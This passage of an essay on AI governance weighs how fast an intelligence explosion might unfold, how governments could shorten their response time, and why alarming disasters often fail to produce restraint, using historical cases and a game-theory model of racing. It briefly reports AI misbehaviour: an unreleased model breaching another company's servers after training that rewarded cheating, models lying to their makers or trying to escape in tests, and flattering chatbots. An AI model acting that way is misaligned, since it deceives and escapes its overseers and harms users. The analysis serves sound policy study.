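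Cotra explains that for AI progress to double in speed, software would have to improve more than twice as fast. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better software, and AI researchers directly speed up only the software. To double the total, software would have to improve three times as fast if it normally supplies half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds.

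Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computing matter equally, so doubling the rate of software improvement takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff there informally report about twelve times, though people have misjudged their own speedup before. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

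Cotra considers the METR report much more informative about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack. But governments responded to the attack with an accord and a series of inquiries, and did very little after the report.

Estimates of how long the intelligence explosion itself would last are rougher. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicts AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. At those rates, the same step would take 16 to 18 months. Patel (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026) expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year and lead to superintelligence by 2030, or plausibly in 2027.

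Naam (2026) makes a serious case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that progress will be slower. Naam calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Each gain takes more effort than the last, so AI may have to keep improving just to maintain the current pace of progress. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's report made that claim out of date 39 days later. The rest of the argument could still hold, because a laboratory can double its pace once and stay there without starting an intelligence explosion. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

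Experiments may be the tighter limit. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought, discusses methods that work well only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A million AI researchers with small experimental budgets might overlook the next such method. The episode also explains that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be harder to govern than one that needed new chips and factories, because governments can see a factory being built, but software could improve inside existing data centres.

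The forecasts are unstable. In the three months to April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months.

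If an explosion takes about a year, a government could sign an accord or even a treaty before it ended, but an ordinary law begun at the start would arrive more than a year too late. If Naam is right, the ordinary law might well be in time. Mowshowitz advises having a plan that works in both cases, and a fast response does, since being ready early has little downside.

### Shortening the lag

Governments save the most time when they already have the power to act when a warning arrives. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft a day after a panel blew out of a plane over Oregon, and the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models a day after Amazon's chief executive described a jailbreak. Even if capability doubles every three months, it grows by less than 1% in a day.

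Officials who can act quickly can also make mistakes more quickly. They based the June export letter on weak evidence and a contested reading of an old law. A statute could reduce this risk by making an emergency halt expire after a few weeks unless the agency published its reasons and a court could review them. The company would still lose money during the halt, but the government could act without waiting two years.

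When governments have no suitable power to use, drafting rules beforehand saves time. Diplomats finished the Chernobyl conventions in five months partly because the IAEA had already written guidelines on the same subjects. A law's start date also matters. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028, after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to exist. Legislators could have the emergency powers start immediately and the slower duties start later.

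Officials also need to know how they would respond to a warning. A strategy from RAND, an American research organisation, recommends "break-glass plans" for crises and building regulatory expertise in advance, according to a summary in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2026). Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see aliens who will land in thirty years. He argues that a government that put off preparing would be procrastinating unless it could produce a schedule of what it would start and when.

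One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that people obey fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. Another suggested asking AI researchers to name their own alarm in advance, and a third wanted them to say how much notice it would give. Governments could also choose an alarm in advance and practise their response. For instance, officials could commit in writing to inspect a laboratory within a week if its pace is estimated to have doubled.

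A useful rehearsal might begin with a late-night report that an unreleased model has entered another company's servers. Officials would have to find out who can confirm it, who has the authority to order a halt, which law applies and whether the laboratory can carry out the order. The exercise could expose a breakdown in communication, like the one at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, in time to fix it before a real incident. Officials would also time each step to learn how long a real response might take.

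## Why an alarming event may not lead to restraint

Officials who have rehearsed an emergency still have to decide how to interpret a real one. Many people who worry about AI expect a bad enough accident to make that decision easy. In the LessWrong forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, the pseudonymous writer lc (2022) argued that if an AI laboratory caused a major disaster, the public would demand heavy restrictions and get them.

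Sceptics had pointed to COVID-19, which killed millions of people without leading to much preparation for the next pandemic. lc thought this comparison misleading because most people saw the pandemic as a natural event, whereas a nuclear accident has an operator to blame and voters think it should never happen. lc imagined a technology company selling an AI agent that customers installed in household devices, power systems or weapons, and groups of these agents then attacking people and killing many. In that scenario, politicians would compete to condemn the company, and Congress would set up a body like the one that approves drugs.

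The nuclear record supports only part of this, because the Three Mile Island accident led to temporary halts and new requirements but did not end reactor construction. A similar reaction to an AI disaster might stop particular systems for months without stopping development. lc expected only that restrictions might delay the most dangerous AI a little.

Readers of lc's post argued that inspectors can detect uranium but would have more difficulty detecting AI research, because anyone can order computer chips and the research looks much like other computing. Another reader expected a large disaster to bring strong rules, but thought that small disasters caused by weaker systems were more likely and would not bring them.

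At least one AI company's chief executive seems to share lc's expectation. Stuart Russell says this person told him that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make governments regulate. In February 2026, NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quoted Russell as saying that the executive called such a disaster the best case. Gardels explains in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that without one, governments would not intervene until a much bigger and perhaps irreversible disaster occurred. The evidence is second-hand and concerns one unnamed person, who also has an interest in believing that only a catastrophe could stop the company's work.

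Such a disaster may well come. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is only a matter of time. But governments have failed to restrain dangerous activities after past alarming events, for several reasons.

### How an alarm can fail

People may never agree on what caused an alarming event. COVID-19 led to between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Some biosecurity experts had already warned about laboratory leaks, especially from gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or more lethal. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began with a leak. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that the possibility of a leak should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, since few scientists do them and the benefits have been negligible. In August 2025, gain-of-function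 research continued around the world with few limits, and the subject had become more partisan.

An earlier American decision suggests how much the uncertainty about COVID-19's origin mattered. In the summer of 2014, a mistake at a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. Nobody fell ill. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and two other viruses. No president ordered a comparable pause after COVID-19 began until May 2025, more than five years later. The 2014 accidents were far less serious than the pandemic, but nobody disputed what had happened.

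An AI disaster could be just as hard to attribute. A virus designed with a chatbot's help might look like any other, and the company that stored the conversation would have a reason not to disclose it. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face are easier to attribute because developers keep logs of what their agents did.

People may also agree that AI was involved in an incident but conclude that they need more of it. *Will there be warning shots?* describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies then argue that they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics, or that a smarter model would have seen through the terrorist's request. Anthropic made a similar argument in November 2025, when it disclosed that hackers had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. It said it should keep developing such models because the same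 abilities were crucial for defence.

That answer may be correct, and Hugging Face did use AI tools to catch its intruders. But a company can give the same answer after an attack of any size, so no attack would ever count against building a more capable model.

Developers may also repair one fault and leave the underlying problem. In 2025, after reports linked flattering chatbots to psychosis and suicide, developers tried to train the flattery away, but it was still a problem that August. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts this with the 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials had made it worse. NASA later sent seven crews to land on the Moon, and six of them landed.

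AI developers can seldom trace misbehaviour to a faulty part, because a model's behaviour comes from training and nobody designs it piece by piece. They can sometimes find a cause in the training, as OpenAI did when it partly blamed the Hugging Face breach on training that had rewarded cheating. But a change to training is harder to check than a replaced part.

Small failures can also make larger ones seem normal. In November 1981 hot gas damaged a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the shuttle landed safely. As more seals came back damaged, managers began to treat some damage as an acceptable risk, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

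*Will there be warning shots?* predicts the same for AI. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the supplement calls the reaction "a collective shrug". The White House's angry demand for incident reports in October 2026 fits this prediction less well because it followed a summer of similar disclosures, though by then the federal government was itself a target.

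Political division could also weaken the response. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 study, argues that the misinformation and polarisation around COVID-19 have made focusing events less able to draw attention to wider problems. If rival camps each have a ready explanation for any disaster, a new disaster may only confirm what they already believe.

### Sputnik and the decision to go faster

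An alarming event can also lead a government to speed up work on the technology that caused the alarm. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. In the terms used for AI, the launch was a capability demonstration. It hurt nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

President Eisenhower was less worried than the public, because secret spy plane flights had shown that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. Congress and the press wanted action anyway. In February 1958 the government created the agency now called DARPA to fund advanced military research. The law establishing NASA followed in July, and in September Eisenhower signed an act that funded teaching in science, mathematics and languages. Congress raised the National Science Foundation's budget for 1959 to $134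 million, nearly $100 million more than the year before.

Spending on space grew even faster. NASA's predecessor had a budget of $89 million in 1958. NASA had $401 million in 1960 and $5.9 billion in 1966, more than 4% of all federal spending. Sputnik explains only part of this growth, since much of the later money went toward sending people to the Moon. President Kennedy decided to do that in 1961, also after a Soviet achievement: Yuri Gagarin had become the first person in space.

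Americans reacted this way because the alarming capability belonged to a rival. A report that AI was doing most of the research at a Chinese laboratory might have the same effect in Washington, where Trump called off an executive order in May 2026 because he wanted to protect the American lead. Even a figure from an American laboratory can lead a competitor to automate its research faster. A capability metric can therefore move a government well away from restraint.

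### Why a bigger shared disaster may not slow a race

The economist David Tan has tried to show mathematically why fear of a disaster might not stop a race. In the model of Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two rivals are developing artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. Five quantities determine what each can expect:

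- *V* is the value of the prize if the AI is safe.
- *S* is the follower's share of that prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero.
- *π* is the chance that the AI is safe.
- *D* is the cost of a disaster to each side if it is not.
- *I* is what the leader spends to deploy.

The expected payoffs are:

*leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*follower = SπV − (1 − π)D*

The term for disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because an AI that escapes control harms everyone, whoever built it. A player is indifferent between leading and following when the two payoffs are equal:

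*(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I = SπV − (1 − π)D*

The disaster term cancels, which leaves

*V = I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)*

If the prize is worth more than this threshold, each player prefers to go first. The threshold no longer includes *D*, so a worse disaster does not raise it.

Suppose the prize is worth 30, deployment costs 10, each side would lose 100 in a disaster, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets no share of the prize. The leader's expected payoff is 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and the follower's is −20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 37.5. Raising the disaster loss to 1,000 would widen it to between 12.5 and 262.5.

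Tan concludes that a warning shot will not change the race by itself. It may convince both sides that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* does not affect their choice. A warning shot could even make things worse if each side trusts its own AI more than its rival's, because a side that expects its rival to cause a disaster has a further reason to win the race, and that reason grows with the size of the disaster.

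The result depends on some strong assumptions, and changing them one at a time shows which matter. Each row below starts from the same example:

| Change to the example | Expected payoff from leading | Expected payoff from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | −20 | Lead |
| Disaster costs each side 1,000 | −186 | −200 | Lead |
| Disaster costs 1,000 and the rival's AI is only 70% likely to be safe | −186 | −300 | Lead |
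| Disaster costs the leader an extra 100 | −26 | −20 | Wait |
| Either side's AI is only 30% likely to be safe | −71 | −70 | Wait |
| Disaster costs 1,000 and there is an even chance that the rival never deploys | −186 | −100 | Wait |

Tan assumes in the basic model that a disaster costs both sides the same. If the costs differ and the follower gets no share, the threshold becomes

*V = (I + (1 − π)(leader's cost − follower's cost)) ÷ π*

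The formula depends only on the difference between a disaster's harm to the developer that causes it and its harm to a competitor. Human extinction would harm both equally, so Tan's result holds. But a smaller disaster usually harms the developer that caused it more. Boeing could not deliver its best-selling aircraft for 20 months, while its rival Airbus could keep selling. An AI company whose product killed people could expect lawsuits and lost customers, so a warning shot that made those losses clear could slow the race. Under the same formula, the race would speed up if the leader could push most of the harm onto others.

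The assumption that the rival will deploy anyway is just as important. Tan points out that in a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back may avoid war altogether, so a first strike becomes less attractive as the war it would start becomes more destructive. The last row of the table shows the same logic for AI, where the size of the disaster matters again if restraint by one side might lead to restraint by both. Tan cites a 2025 RAND report in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. Their model covers the choice before a race begins, while Tan's starts with the race already under way.

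A warning might also lower both sides' estimate of *π*, the chance that the AI will be safe. That makes the prize less likely and raises the threshold, even if the costs are equal. Tan considers only a change in *D* when discussing warning shots, but people learn from an accident about the odds of failure as well as its cost.

Tan proposes two ways for governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to deposit a large sum before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. Or they could sign a treaty that guarantees the follower part of the prize. In the example, a 40% share would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment is worth the risk for both sides combined. A deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to have the same effect, and Tan admits that nobody could deposit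 that much if the disaster were the end of the world, though smaller deposits would still help. Tan accepts that a warning shot could lead to restraint if it was severe enough to get such measures adopted.

Two American companies differ from two countries because one government can bind them both. Russell's account of the industry suggests that the companies might even welcome this. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes Russell as saying that each leading chief executive wants to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the executive. According to Gardels, Russell says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did. If an accident led a government to halt all its country's AI laboratories at once, these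 executives would get what they say they want, though the race with other countries would remain.

### Could leaders act without a disaster?

Some AI safety advocates think it is a mistake to look to oil spills and plane crashes when asking what kind of disaster would lead governments to restrain AI. Those accidents seldom threaten the politicians who regulate them, so politicians can wait for public anger before acting. An AI that took control would threaten the politicians themselves. Advocates argue that politicians who understood this would treat it like a possible war with a rival power and act before anyone died. Their favourite example is the atomic bomb. Governments understood what it could do before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to abolish it.

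The US government responded to a calculation about the atomic bomb before any disaster, but this is a poor example of restraint. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee that October, and by 1942 the United States was racing to build its own. The warning led the government to go faster, as Sputnik later did.

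International negotiations to control nuclear weapons began only after bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and punish violations, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the weapons first. Neither side would take the first risk, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The two powers signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to war.

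Governments have sometimes imposed limits without waiting for an accident. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government ownership of the materials used in bombs and reactors, and American companies could not own a reactor until 1954, although no company had misused the technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anybody had stationed one there. But the American law left the government free to build bombs, and the treaty took away no weapon that either superpower relied on. Leaders who understand a danger can evidently restrain others, or give up something they do not yet need. Giving up a lead is much harder, and a limit on automated AI research would require leaders to do that.

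### Conditions for an international agreement

Writers on AI governance have proposed five conditions for a disaster to produce an international agreement: a capable international body, a clear cause, harm across borders, aligned political interests and a ready solution. The nuclear accidents gave this list limited support, and epidemics provide another test:

| Outbreak | Deaths | New international law |
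|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–2003 | About 800 | Stronger duties to report outbreaks, adopted in 2005 |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 | About 11,000 | No new treaty |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | 15 to 35 million | Amended health regulations in 2024 and a pandemic treaty in 2025 |

Of SARS, Ebola and COVID-19, SARS killed the fewest people and led to new law the soonest. The World Health Organization (WHO) had been revising its rules since 1995, so the revision was well under way when the outbreak came. After Ebola, critics said the WHO had been slow to declare an emergency and called for better coordination, but no new treaty resulted. The agreement reached after COVID-19 has no direct means of enforcement, does not include the United States, and left the details of how countries share samples of dangerous germs for later talks.

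The WHO existed throughout, and all three diseases crossed borders, so those two conditions cannot explain the different results. The presence or absence of a ready solution fits the results better. Political interests probably mattered too, but this condition is hard to test because people usually take governments' agreement as evidence that interests were aligned. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and the usual discussions cover fewer than ten disasters, so several different lists of conditions would fit the same cases equally well.

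The list still helps identify what an AI disaster would lack. No AI agency has the standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986, and the United States and China see themselves as competitors. Governments could create such an agency before a disaster, but they can do much less about the rivalry, which a disaster might ease or worsen depending on whose AI caused it.

### Remembered disasters and counted ones

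Chernobyl and Three Mile Island come up often in arguments about AI partly because governments responded to them. Few people outside the industry remember the 1975 accident at the Leningrad reactor, which led to little change. Suppose five of 100 alarming events change the law. If people remember all five but only five of the other 95, half the events they remember will have changed the law, which is ten times the true rate. People can also make the opposite error by citing COVID-19 as proof that nobody ever learns from disasters.

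Researchers can avoid this by choosing a type of event first and then looking at what followed each time. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes tended to prompt discussion of how to prevent damage, while hurricanes mainly prompted discussion of relief for victims. Birkland attributed the difference to a broad and cohesive group of earthquake specialists ready to press for prevention. For oil spills and nuclear accidents, where somebody was to blame, the story people told about the cause mattered a great deal.

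Studies of larger samples are less encouraging. Deegan (2003), in *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making*, asserted that many disasters do not keep a problem on the national agenda for long, and later statistical work on natural hazards is broadly consistent with this. In 2021 Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues compared 85 countries over eight years. After allowing for differences in income, starting policies and types of hazard, they found that countries with more disasters, or deadlier and costlier ones, had generally not improved their policies for reducing disaster risk any more than other countries had.

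A second study by Nohrstedt and colleagues (2022) covered 549 cities. In countries with more capacity to adapt, costly disasters did lead cities to take more precautions, particularly against the type they had just had. Deaths had little effect. Where disasters were more frequent, cities did less about *other* types of hazard, which resembles the habit of fixing one fault and neglecting the rest.

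Floods and storms are familiar, however, and nobody causes them on purpose. Mass shootings may be a closer comparison with AI accidents, because people can blame somebody and organised groups disagree about the remedy. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied 25 years of gun legislation in American states. They found that a mass shooting led a state's legislators to introduce about 15% more gun bills over the next year. Democratic-controlled legislatures did not pass significantly more gun laws as a result, and Republican-controlled ones passed more laws that *loosened* gun restrictions.

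These studies undermine the assumption that disasters normally lead to restraint, and the evidence on shootings suggests that the party in power may determine whether laws become stricter or looser. A large AI disaster could still change policy, because the studies measure average effects, and one extraordinary event can matter a great deal without shifting an average. New technologies also frighten people differently than floods do.

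### Hoping for a disaster and preparing for one

Some people who want AI restrictions say openly that they hope for a warning shot. Others in the movement find this callous, because the people who would die are among those it exists to protect, and none of them agreed to die as a warning to others. The hope can also do practical harm. A campaigner who expects people to be persuaded by an accident has less reason to persuade them now, and a chief executive who believes only a catastrophe can bring regulation has an excuse to carry on until one happens.

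People can prepare for a disaster without wanting one. Hospital staff who keep extra blood in case of a train crash would be glad never to use it. The same is true of a legislator who drafts an emergency law or an agency that trains investigators, as long as they would still prevent the accident if they could. Much of this work is useful even if no disaster happens, such as explaining the evidence to the public. People are unlikely to see an event as a warning unless they already have some idea of the danger it points to.

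One risk of preparation is that people will use any disaster to get what they already wanted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who had long wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq had an opportunity to do so, though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. *Will there be warning shots?* mentions the invasion as a precedent for how prepared politicians might turn a minor AI disaster into a ban on superintelligence. But many Americans later concluded that their government had misled them about the war, which makes the precedent uncomfortable for anyone who wants such a ban to last. Advocates could reduce this danger by writing down beforehand which kinds of event would justify each restriction and which would not.
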